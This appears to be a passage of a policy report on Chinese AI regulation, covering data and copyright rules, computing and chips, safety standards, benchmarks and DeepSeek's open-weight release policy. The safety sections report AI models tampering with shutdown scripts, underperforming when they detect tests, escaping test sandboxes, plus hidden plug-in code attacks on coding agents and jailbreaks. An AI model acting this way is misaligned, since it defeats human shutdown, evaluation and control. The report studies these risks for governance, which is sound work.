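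The draft is also lenient towards companies that discover a legal problem with their data after building a model. They would have to accept any liability the law imposes, but could keep their rights in the model. American regulators have sometimes been stricter. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Losing a model that took months to train would hurt a developer far more than paying damages.

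It is less certain how much protection the final text would give. It would be a set of "opinions", a policy document that ranks below a departmental rule and cannot override a statute. Much of the draft is worded in terms of "supporting", "encouraging" or "exploring" things, without requiring them. A judge might treat a registry certificate as good evidence but would not have to. The legislature would probably need to put the three rights into a law to make them secure against everyone, which may be the most useful thing Wang's promised data legislation could do.

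### The copyright gap

The right to use a dataset does not include a licence for the books in it. If Moonshot bought a registered collection of 10,000 novels from a data broker, the draft would give it the right to use the collection, but the novelists would still own their copyrights. If the broker never got their permission, the novelists could sue Moonshot. The registration certificate might help Moonshot show that it had been careful, but it would not settle whether training on a novel without permission is illegal.

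Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026) summarises an official commentary by Supreme People's Court staff on how the drafters of the September opinion divided over this question before leaving it open. Some wanted to treat training as fair use, or simply as not infringing. They compared it to a person learning from books, and argued that it does not interfere with the normal sale of a work and does not usually reproduce it. They also argued that because a large model learns from a vast number of works by scattered authors, the cost of getting permission from each would hold back the industry.

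The other side replied that models sometimes reproduce the works they learned from, or produce text that competes with them. They also thought that training takes too many forms for one rule, since a university experiment and a commercial product may deserve different treatment. Finally, they objected that training does not fit any of the uses permitted by the Copyright Law and its regulations. This seems to me the hardest objection for a court to overcome, because even a judge who accepted every policy argument for an exemption would need to find a legal basis for it in the statute.

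Judges therefore probably cannot fill this gap, but legislation could. Lin Tao (2025), in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, proposed exempting training from intellectual property law, as part of an approach that would be lenient about a model's inputs and strict about its outputs. The legislature could also let authors opt out of having their work used for training, or allow training in return for a standard fee. The data administration's draft leans towards compensation. It encourages AI companies to buy data, swap it for other data or for access to their models, and offer creators free AI tools in return.

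Until there is a statute, the risk comes mostly from what a model produces. According to the STAR Market Daily's *大模型“吃”了全网的语料 “合理使用”与侵权的边界如何划清？* (2026), a district court in Shanghai decided the city's first copyright case over a large AI model in November 2025. The case concerned characters from the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. Fu Gang, a lawyer quoted in the article, warned that even a paid licence leaves some risk if the seller's rights are defective or the licence does not cover the actual use.

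Good records would help in either case. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Yicai that the biggest breakthrough in the court's opinion was requiring companies to produce them when they deny infringement, because this lets courts look inside the "black box". The data administration's draft also supports keeping records of where data came from, who authorised its use and how the company processed it. DeepSeek and Moonshot may need such records more than a developer of closed models. Because their models' weights are open, a rights holder can test as often as it likes whether the models will reproduce a novel, and would probably find it easier to gather initial evidence against the two companies.

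### Shared training data

The state also wants to make more data available. By the middle of 2026 China had built more than 120,000 "high-quality datasets", according to the NDRC statement of 31 July reproduced by Zhitongcaijing (2026), a financial news service. The NDRC promised to open up more data and speed up work on corpora, the large collections of text and other material that developers use for training. It is hard to judge how useful the datasets are from their number alone, without knowing their size or the terms on which a company can get them.

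Lin considered Chinese training data too scarce, too poor in quality and too scattered, and wanted research institutes to publish open datasets and the government to build a single national platform for public data. A government plan completed in June 2026 concentrates on datasets for particular industries. CSET's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), a translation of the plan's April draft, includes a note that identifies data for systems that deal with the physical world, such as robots, as an especially tight bottleneck.

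Datasets of this kind would help a company adapt a model to steelmaking or medicine. They would help less with the general training of Kimi or a DeepSeek model, which depends on huge amounts of ordinary text and code. Alibaba may gain more because it can sell industrial customers both the adapted models and the computing power to run them. A law could help more developers by giving them all access to public data on equal terms, though no published text does this.

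### The computing build-out

The government has so far relied more on investment than on law in dealing with computing power. At the end of June 2026, China had 2.8 times as much computing capacity for AI as a year earlier, and its first cluster of 100,000 AI chips made entirely in China had gone into operation. Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026) points out that the NDRC had rarely spoken about computing power before 2026 but discussed it at three monthly briefings in a row that year.

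The NDRC also cited a projection that investment in the computing network could reach 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, or about US$550 billion at the rate used in China Daily's *AI Trumpeted as Powerhouse of China's Economic Development* (2026). Xu (2026), in *NDRC: Advancing Major Project Construction*, reported that the NDRC expected investment in the electricity grid to exceed 5 trillion yuan over the same period, which is a similar scale. The 4 trillion yuan is an estimate by unnamed institutions, not a state budget, and companies are supposed to provide most of it.

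The NDRC gave its growth figure as a multiple without the underlying amount, and a national total does not show how much of the capacity is good enough to train a leading model. A hundred thousand chips in one cluster can work on a single model if the connections between them are fast enough, but the same number spread over fifty small centres would be of little use for a large training run, though they could answer users' questions. The NDRC's promise in July to cut waste in building computing centres suggests that officials know about this problem.

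### Foreign and domestic chips

China's supply of chips depends on both the US and Chinese governments. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to the H800, a weaker chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. But in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved buyers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue.

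Beijing has also discouraged the use of foreign chips. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in another chip made for China, the H20. That November, Reuters reported that the government had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. In May 2026, according to Xu, the NDRC's spokesman said the government was guiding work to adapt Chinese models to Chinese chips so that the country could be self-reliant. By July, the NDRC reported that this work was speeding up. Neither NDRC statement forbids private companies to train on foreign chips.

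Adapting a model to chips not made by Nvidia is laborious because most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips and programming tools. Engineers have to rewrite the code that controls the calculations and check that the results are still accurate. Sometimes they change the model too. In August 2025 DeepSeek said it had chosen a number format for its V3.1 model to suit Chinese chips that were about to come out. Running a finished model on a new chip is usually easier than training one on it, because training uses thousands of chips together for weeks and a fault in one can hold up the rest.

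The three companies differ in their access to computing power. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the American restrictions began, and DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. Moonshot's developers said in an online discussion in November 2025 that they also used H800s and had fewer chips than their American competitors. Part of Alibaba's 2024 investment in Moonshot was credit for Alibaba's cloud, according to press reports. Neither start-up publishes a full account of its chips, so it is unclear how much of their present capacity is rented or Chinese-made.

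Alibaba has more options because it designs chips itself. Its chip unit, T-Head, plans to start mass production of a new AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, in the first quarter of 2027, according to the technology site DoNews (*平头哥最新一代芯片量产在即，马云现身为员工加油鼓劲*, 2026). A rule that favoured domestic chips could therefore bring Alibaba customers while forcing DeepSeek and Moonshot to spend engineers' time moving their software to those chips.

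### What a law on computing power could change

No national statute deals specifically with computing power, and Wang did not describe one, so the likely contents of such a law have to be inferred from related policies. If its purpose is to supply computing power, it could set common technical standards so that developers can move work between computing centres, give small companies access to publicly funded capacity, or make subsidies permanent. If lawmakers also covered supply-chain security, which appears in the State Council's legislative plan, they might require security reviews of chips or set a minimum share of domestic chips.

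Such a law would apply to Alibaba as both a supplier and a user of computing power. As a supplier, it might have to connect its data centres to a national network, publish its terms or treat competing developers equally. Equal treatment would matter to Moonshot, which may rent computing power from Alibaba while competing with its Qwen models. When training its own models, Alibaba would face the same chip requirements as everyone else, though it could meet them partly with T-Head's chips.

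DeepSeek's figures for V3 allow a comparison of owned and rented computing capacity. The company says the full training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. It priced the run as if it had rented the chips at US$2 an hour, which gives the well-known figure of about US$5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Leading models have grown since 2024, but the legal differences between owning and renting would be the same for a larger run.

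| Question | On the developer's own chips | On chips rented from Alibaba's cloud | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows about the run? | The developer | Alibaba also knows who the customer is and how many chips it uses, and for how long | How cloud services work |
| Who may reuse the training data? | The developer, within its rights | Alibaba would need the customer's explicit permission | Draft data rules, if they treat the cloud provider as a contractor |
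| Who would benefit from a subsidy for renting? | Nobody | The developer; a 20 per cent voucher would save about US$1.1 million | Inference; no such national entitlement exists |
| Who would report a very large run, if a law required it? | The developer | Alibaba, the developer or both | Inference; officials have not proposed this duty |
| Who would have to meet a domestic-chip quota? | The developer | Probably Alibaba, as owner of the chips | Inference |

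The table suggests that regulators would find rented capacity easier to supervise. A few large cloud companies could report on hundreds of customers, while a developer with its own cluster would have to report on itself. A law that placed heavy obligations only on cloud providers might encourage rich developers to buy their own chips, an option smaller developers would not have.

### What legislation could add for algorithms

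Registering an algorithm does not give its developer a property right in it or prove that it behaves as described on the form. New legislation could address either gap, but a property right would protect developers, while checking their descriptions would subject them to more scrutiny.

The State Council's intellectual property plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for better rules to protect algorithms, according to the Supreme People's Court's announcement of its AI opinion. At present a developer can keep a method secret or try to patent it, and the court's opinion makes the rules for patenting clearer. According to Yicai, an AI invention can qualify for a patent if it uses technical means that follow the laws of nature to solve a technical problem. A purely mathematical improvement with no technical application would probably not qualify. The application has to explain the invention well enough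 for an ordinary specialist to reproduce it. A person who used AI to make the invention counts as the inventor if they contributed creatively to its substance.

Stronger protection for algorithms would help the three companies unequally. Alibaba has trade secrets to protect in its closed models. DeepSeek publishes detailed papers on its methods, so it can't claim the published methods as trade secrets. It could still patent them, but it would generally have to apply before publishing, because Chinese patent law requires an invention to be new. Broad patents held by larger companies could hurt DeepSeek and Moonshot if those patents covered techniques that every developer needs.

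The second gap is in checking what algorithms do. A law could require a company to test a registered algorithm for discrimination, keep the results and show them to an inspector. Under the September opinion, courts already hold a business liable for harm it has caused by using an algorithm to charge customers unreasonably different prices for the same thing, China Youth Daily reported. This affects Alibaba mainly through its shopping sites, where algorithms decide what customers see and may influence what they pay. DeepSeek and Moonshot are much less exposed because they run no large online shops.

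Inspectors would need to see more of an algorithm than the public does, and companies will worry that their methods could leak to competitors. A workable law would have to state who may see the details and what happens to officials who disclose them. The Interim Measures already require inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential, but only for generative services offered to the public. A general rule could extend this protection to the algorithms Alibaba uses in its shops and to unreleased models.

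## Safety standards and ethics review across a model's life

The life-cycle standards that Wang promised can build on the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the committee that drafts many of China's AI security standards, has published a version every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, seven weeks before Wang spoke. Under this version, companies should build safety into a product's design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio report. A life-cycle standard would have to cover almost exactly these stages, so the framework is probably the best guide to what regulators might ask of the three companies.

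The framework is not binding. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compared version 2.0 with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI risk framework, but expected China to turn its version into binding standards much faster.

### What changed between versions 2.0 and 3.0

Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework mostly set out goals. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likened it to a "declaration" and version 2.0, from September 2025, to an "instruction manual". Version 2.0 contained more than 30 measures, divided among development, deployment, operation and use.

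It also introduced a way to grade risk, so that dangerous systems would face stricter requirements than harmless ones. The grade depends on how capable the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. There are five levels, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a bulletin on Chinese standards for European readers. Kimi might be rated low-risk when it helps a student with homework and high-risk when it controls equipment at a power station. Moonshot may not know how a customer plans to use the model, especially if the customer downloaded it and runs it privately.

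TC260 prepared version 3.0 with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, and other institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The main new subject is agents, AI systems that plan a task and carry it out with other software. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has separate sections on agents and robots, and a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave the reason in a television interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Earlier technology mostly moved people's offline behaviour online, Wen said, but what an agent does online can now cause harm offline.

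#### Loss of control

TC260 took loss of control seriously in version 2.0, but discussed it in general terms. An appendix of principles put human control first, and Sheehan and Singer noted that the suggested remedies included "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Version 3.0 is more specific about what could go wrong. TC260 lists flaws in models themselves, including breaking rules to finish a task, taking permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions.

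A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. In other cases, models broke out of an isolated test environment and into real systems to improve their scores.

These examples create a problem for any standard that relies on testing, because if a model can recognise a test, a good result may show only how it behaves when it detects one. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. A developer might therefore have to show how it checked for this, for instance by comparing how the model behaves in obvious tests and in realistic tasks.

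The preface goes further and warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, which could put the speed and direction of its development beyond human control. Shortly before, in late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The two documents come from different bodies, so the difference may not reflect a change of view. But because TC260 drafts standards, its concerns are more likely to become requirements for developers.

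#### Biological misuse

In version 2.0, TC260 warned of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and said terrorists might obtain this knowledge through AI. According to China Daily, TC260 explained that models often learn from broad datasets that may include the basics of these subjects. It proposed keeping sensitive data from high-risk fields out of training.

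The subject had become more urgent by the time version 3.0 appeared. A headline of 10 September 2026 in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from combining AI and biology, and from loss of control. In the principles of version 3.0, TC260 calls for prompt measures against threats to human survival and for work on shared rules for catastrophic risks. Both calls are broad enough to cover an engineered pathogen, but neither specifies what a developer should do about one.

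Filtering data is difficult because the same paper on how a virus spreads may help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, and a model that has never seen such papers would be less useful to doctors. Moonshot's experience with hacking suggests that a filter may also leave much of the ability in place. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but the previous Kimi model had scored only 33 per cent. If biology works in a similar way, a standard that required only a filter would be too weak, and developers would also have to test what the finished model could still help someone do.

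### What a developer would have to show at each stage

Version 2.0 recommends being able to restore an earlier version of a model during development. Suppose Moonshot updates Kimi and finds the next day that it now gives dangerous advice about medicines. If Moonshot has kept the old weights and the software that ran them, it can switch back within hours while it looks for the fault. As proof, it could show an inspector the stored versions, a record of what changed in each, and the results of a practice rollback.

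Restoring an older model works badly as a safety measure once a developer has published the weights. DeepSeek can do it on its own servers, but it cannot make anyone else do so. In version 3.0, TC260 lists the inability to update or repair every copy as a weakness of open models. It also notes that people can remove an open model's safeguards, while outsiders have trouble auditing a closed model. A standard that addressed both problems would need different tests for DeepSeek's published models and for the Qwen models that Alibaba keeps closed.

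For deployment, Geopolitechs gives the example of checking third-party tools for security flaws. An agent built on Qwen might use one company's calendar, another's payment service and a stranger's free plug-in. Alibaba would have to list these components, scan them and show that it had fixed any flaws it found. Ordinary scanning may not be enough. AI Safety in China summarised an experiment in which researchers hid malicious code in the helper scripts of plug-ins for coding agents and made the accompanying instructions look harmless. The attack succeeded 95 per cent of the time across four models, compared with 11 per cent for a cruder version. An inspector would therefore want to know whether the developer had compared each plug-in's instructions with its code.

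The main measure for operation is keeping logs. A useful log for an agent would record the user's request, the tools the agent used, its permissions and the changes it made. If an agent deleted a company's files, the developer could then work out whether the user, the model or a plug-in had caused it. The Cybersecurity Law already requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, but these do not necessarily record an agent's decisions. Detailed logs also contain a lot of information about users. Since the Interim Measures restrict collecting personal information and keeping identifiable chat records, a standard would have to specify what to record and when to delete it.

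Version 2.0 recommends telling people at the use stage not to enter sensitive data or rely too much on AI. Compliance with this measure is the easiest to prove, because the company only has to show an inspector the on-screen notice. The measure is probably also the least effective, since most people ignore such notices. A stricter standard could require evidence that the warning changed what users did.

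Withdrawing models has received less attention. A reasonable rule for chatbots would require the company to warn customers, give them time to switch models and delete personal data it no longer needs. DeepSeek could do all this for its own service, but anyone with a copy of a published model could keep running it.

Someone would have to check the evidence for each of these measures. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state television that the system combines a company's own assessment with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said China still lacked regular professional tests for polluted training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards. Until such tests exist, a standard could require DeepSeek to show that its training data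 is clean without giving it an agreed way to do so.

### How recommended standards become binding

Wen Yuheng described the framework as a yardstick that regulators can use to measure companies, even though it is not compulsory. Recommended standards can gain more force than this in several ways.

Filing matters most for the three companies, because developers usually assess their chatbots against the recommended standard for generative AI when they file. If TC260 added a test for dangerous biological knowledge to that standard, and the CAC expected applications to include the result, the test could in effect become a condition of launch without new legislation.

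Customers can also make a standard binding by contract. A public hospital buying an AI assistant could require suppliers, in its tender, to meet a particular standard for keeping logs. Alibaba could refuse and lose the sale, but if it signed, failing to keep the logs would breach the contract. Such terms matter most for companies that sell to hospitals, banks and government offices, and would affect Alibaba's cloud business more than a free chatbot.

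A law or regulation can also refer to a standard. If the comprehensive AI law required developers to test powerful models "in accordance with national standards", the standards would contain the details, which could change every year without another vote in the legislature. The drawback is that a technical committee would decide much of what the law meant in practice.

Standards can also affect liability in two ways that get less attention. Under the Standardization Law, a company that publicly declares that its service meets a standard can face civil liability if the service falls short, even if the standard is only recommended. A judge deciding whether a developer was at fault might also compare its precautions with a well-known standard. The Hangzhou court did something similar when it considered whether the chatbot company had used accuracy measures common in the industry.

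Labelling is the best example of how quickly a framework can lead to a mandatory standard. TC260 published the first framework in September 2024 and a draft plan for the standards to implement it in January 2025. A mandatory labelling standard was in force by September 2025. But the framework does not fully explain this speed, because the CAC had published draft labelling rules within days of it, and labels for synthetic media were already compulsory in some cases. A standard on loss of control would probably take longer because experts still disagree about how to test for it.

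TC260 has begun work on some of the standards likely to come next. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. In 2026 it published a 90-page report on agents that identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China. Six of the proposed standards are priorities for the next year or two, including security tests for agents and rules for agents that work together. A general security framework is likely to come first.

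Companies help to write these documents. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to version 2.0. TC260's draft *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a guide to the safe use of AI, names 22 drafting organisations, including Alibaba's cloud company, Huawei, Xiaomi and a ByteDance subsidiary, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot. Alibaba may therefore learn of requirements earlier, and it can object if a proposed test would be expensive or pointless. Regulators would also benefit from hearing such objections from companies whose main products are open models.

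### Nearly 200 standards and two official benchmarks

Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) quotes MIIT vice-minister Xin Guobin as saying that China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026. The official 2024 plan, translated by CSET, aimed for far fewer, with a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, but the two figures may not count the same things. Xin was speaking about the whole AI sector, where a standard may set a data format or define a technical term. We cannot tell from his total how many of the standards concern safety or how many are mandatory.

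A standard defines what a company should achieve, while a benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. Two institutes linked to MIIT have worked on safety benchmarks in 2026. In July, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre invited companies and experts to help build one, arguing that existing frameworks could not meet the complex needs of safety governance. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that it would cover 31 risks. The institute plans to combine automated attacks on a model with human supervision. Fuzzing, a common technique for such attacks, uses software to send the model huge numbers of unusual inputs and find those that make it fail.

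The six areas Chen listed are content safety, alignment with values, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. None of the headings mentions weapons or loss of control, though some of the 31 risks might. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, had already added "frontier safety" to its own benchmark in February, with tests for deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

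| Test | Who runs it | What it covers | Does a developer have to take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment for filing | The developer, usually against the national standard | Training data, harmful or banned content, refusals | Yes, before a public launch in China |
| AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | CAICT | Content, attacks, applications, deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse | No general duty |
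| Benchmark announced in July 2026 | National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | 31 risks, including false answers, data leaks and attempts to get around safeguards | No duty announced |

The most important change for the three companies would be to make part of CAICT's frontier tests a condition of release. They would then have to test for dangerous abilities as well as banned answers. The regulator would also have to decide what score makes a model too dangerous to release. That is harder than choosing the questions, because a model that can find flaws in software is useful both to people who repair it and to people who attack it.

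### Ethics review before a project starts

Ethics review comes before filing. On 2 April 2026, MIIT and nine other institutions issued final rules that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which examine projects before they go ahead. The August 2025 draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final rules omit this phrase, AI Safety in China reported.

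The rules apply to developers even if they offer nothing to the public. If Moonshot plans an agent that will handle users' bank accounts, its ethics committee should review the project before engineers build it. A small company without suitable experts can pay an outside service centre to do the review. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. A service centre may carry out either review, but not both for the same project, because it would then be checking its own work.

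The 2023 general rules on science ethics suggest which AI projects are likely to need the second review. Their high-risk list includes systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety is at stake. It also includes models that can mobilise the public or influence its views. The last description is close to the one that brings chatbots into the filing system, so DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen could all meet it.

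How much difference this makes depends on who is on the committee. Senior employees would find it awkward to stop a model that the company had already spent millions of yuan on. They may also know a lot about privacy and discrimination but little about biological weapons or how an agent could escape from a test. CAICT and another standards institute are planning standards for assessing ethical risks, running committees and training reviewers. Xin said in August that several cities were trying out ethics reviews and related services, so the practical details were still being worked out two months before Wang promised ethical norms for the whole life cycle.

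At the start of a project, an ethics committee can ask why the company wants to build a model and who might suffer. It can't know what the finished model will be able to do, because developers often discover new abilities only after training. A life-cycle rule could require the committee to review the project again after it receives the safety test results and before employees or customers get access to the model.

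### What developers publish about safety

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, counted 857 models that nine Chinese developers had released since 2021. The developers had published safety results at launch for nine of the models, or about 1 per cent. This looks like a very poor record, and it suggests that requiring developers to publish results would change their habits more than almost any other part of a life-cycle standard.

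The percentage probably exaggerates the problem. An average of 95 models per developer suggests that the count includes many small or specialised versions, and expecting a full safety report for each would be unreasonable. The percentage also leaves out results published later. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published safety tests of it that September, in the supplement to an article in *Nature*. The tests were of interest to researchers but came too late to help anyone decide whether to adopt the model at launch.

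A company can test a model without publishing the results. In China, a developer has to assess a public chatbot before filing it, and the CAC does not release the assessment, so a model with no published safety results may have answered thousands of test questions. Moonshot's hacking scores show that it measures at least one dangerous ability, and DeepSeek has an internal policy on severe risks.

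But the filing assessment mostly covers training data and the content of answers, so it gives no reason to assume that a developer has checked whether the model would help make a pathogen or resist being shut down. The SemiAnalysis count is therefore weak evidence about how often Chinese developers test for banned content, though it is reasonable evidence that outsiders can seldom see whether they test for more serious dangers such as these.

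Publishing test results would be useful even if every company tested thoroughly. A hospital choosing between Qwen and Kimi could compare their results, and researchers could repeat the tests and find mistakes. Developers would have to leave out some details, such as the exact prompts that made a model produce a dangerous recipe, but they could publish their methods and overall scores.

### What outside tests find

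Outsiders can fill part of the gap by testing models. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that belongs to TC260's AI safety working group, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitor. It tests models from several countries for risks related to cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. For each area, it calculates a risk index that combines what a model can do with how well its safeguards work. A model can therefore score worse because it has become more capable, because it refuses fewer dangerous requests, or both.

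*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that, over the platform's first year of comparisons, the highest risk index any model had reached rose by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. This measure follows the riskiest model so far, so it can never fall, and the typical model may have changed much less.

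The measured risk from OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas. The risk from DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen rose sharply at first and later declined, at least for cyberattacks. Their developers may have improved the safeguards, though an index that combines two measures cannot prove this by itself. Still, the decline suggests that Chinese developers can lower the measured risk while their models continue to improve.

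In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The August figures may not be directly comparable with the earlier percentages because the platform moved to a new version in July.

Government testers have also found weak safeguards. The think tank that gave loss of control a fairly low priority tested models that write code and concluded that most lacked sufficient protection against use in cyberattacks. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the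 comparison. The centre is part of a government that competes with China over AI, and the model is now old, but Chinese and American testers were worried about much the same weakness.

Outside testing is easiest with open models such as DeepSeek's, because researchers can run the weights privately without the public chatbot's filters. With Alibaba's closed models, a tester usually has to use the API and may be unable to tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. Outsiders normally test both kinds of model after release. Only the developer, or someone it gives access, can test a model early enough to delay the launch.

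## Publishing model weights and exporting models

Once DeepSeek or Moonshot has published a model's weights, the company can't see who runs the model, cut off people who misuse it, or repair or recall downloaded copies. A life-cycle rule for open models therefore has to apply mostly before release.

### What a developer gives up

A company can make a chatbot safer by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by running filters on its servers that check users' questions and the model's answers. 刘 (2026) pointed out in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that a release of the model's weights does not include these filters. The trained refusals remain in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can weaken those refusals by training the model further.

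DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its V4-Pro-0813 model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the company's safeguards and 12 per cent of the time with them. One artificial test doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But it suggests that filters can matter a lot, and that results from a company's own chatbot are a poor guide to how the published model will behave.

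A flaw in a published model can also spread to the models that other developers build on it, and only those developers can fix their own versions. The rules for several stages of the life cycle would therefore have little effect on a published model. For example, DeepSeek can keep logs of its own chatbot's activity but has none from a factory that runs the same model on its own machines. If the factory uses the model only internally, the exemption in the Interim Measures also covers the factory.

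### DeepSeek's rules for its own releases

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risks" in the transparency section of its website. The summary said research increasingly suggests that the most advanced general-purpose models could have system-wide consequences, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The policy is internal, so no regulator enforces it. By the next day the file had disappeared from the site, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies that readers had saved. It is unclear why DeepSeek removed the file or whether it has changed the policy.

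The policy covers the risks of large-scale cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For weapons, DeepSeek asks whether a model would make one easier to design, obtain or use. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or people who make very important decisions. Loss of control means that an AI system departs from its intended goals and humans can no longer steer, change or stop it.

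In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards in a particular release channel would reduce the risk enough. The second question matters because a model may be able to deceive people without tending to do so. The answer to the third can depend on the channel, since an API has server-side filters and a download does not. DeepSeek therefore approves online services and published weights separately. If it plans to publish a model's weights, it tests the model without the filters.

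It then compares the model with other companies' models and puts it in one of three tiers for each area:

- **L1:** The model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer it online and publish the weights after its ordinary safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed models. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to certain red lines, apply safeguards, consider releasing it in stages and get the approval of its ethics committee.
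- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin, which it must record internally. The committee must approve publication here too, according to Yicai.

According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release at L2. Removing dangerous material from the training data would be one example.

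The five red lines across the four areas come from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each combines the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and what the model makes possible. A biological red line might describe an untrained person using freely downloaded weights to do something that otherwise takes a specialist. Describing the whole situation is more useful than setting a threshold score on a biology test, because a high-scoring model may be little help to someone who still needs a well-equipped laboratory.

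To judge how close a model is to a red line, DeepSeek estimates how severe and how likely the harm is, and how uncertain those estimates are. It also records the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. Presumably, the marginal contribution is what the model adds to what people can already do with other tools, and the cumulative contribution is the combined effect of many such additions. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

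#### Who decides whether the margin is large enough

The test for L3 models depends heavily on judgment, because DeepSeek has not set a number for the safety margin. It promises that each release will come with a model card that summarises the test results, including any from outside evaluators, and gives the reasons for release. It does not promise to publish the full analysis of the margin. A hospital or a foreign government could therefore learn that DeepSeek judged the margin large enough, but perhaps not how close the decision was.

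DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also separates the teams that evaluate safety from those that manage releases, which should make it harder for a product manager to influence the test results. But no outsider can block a release, and the people who vote on it work for a company that wants to publish its best model before a competitor does.

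DeepSeek has fewer options after release. It monitors news reports and research about its published models and accepts reports of problems. 程 also wrote that DeepSeek's licences and acceptable-use terms cover the harms named in the policy, but the company publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use the material without restriction. Even a stricter licence would mainly give DeepSeek grounds to sue someone it could identify, so it would be little help against an anonymous criminal.

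Under the policy, DeepSeek also protects its systems against theft of model weights, since a thief could release a model that the committee had rejected. This protection matters most for models DeepSeek has decided not to publish.

### An invented model in the three tiers

Heron is a hypothetical DeepSeek model. The table compares its invented scores for dangerous ability, out of 100, with those of the best competing models. In practice, DeepSeek relies on expert judgment as well as test results.

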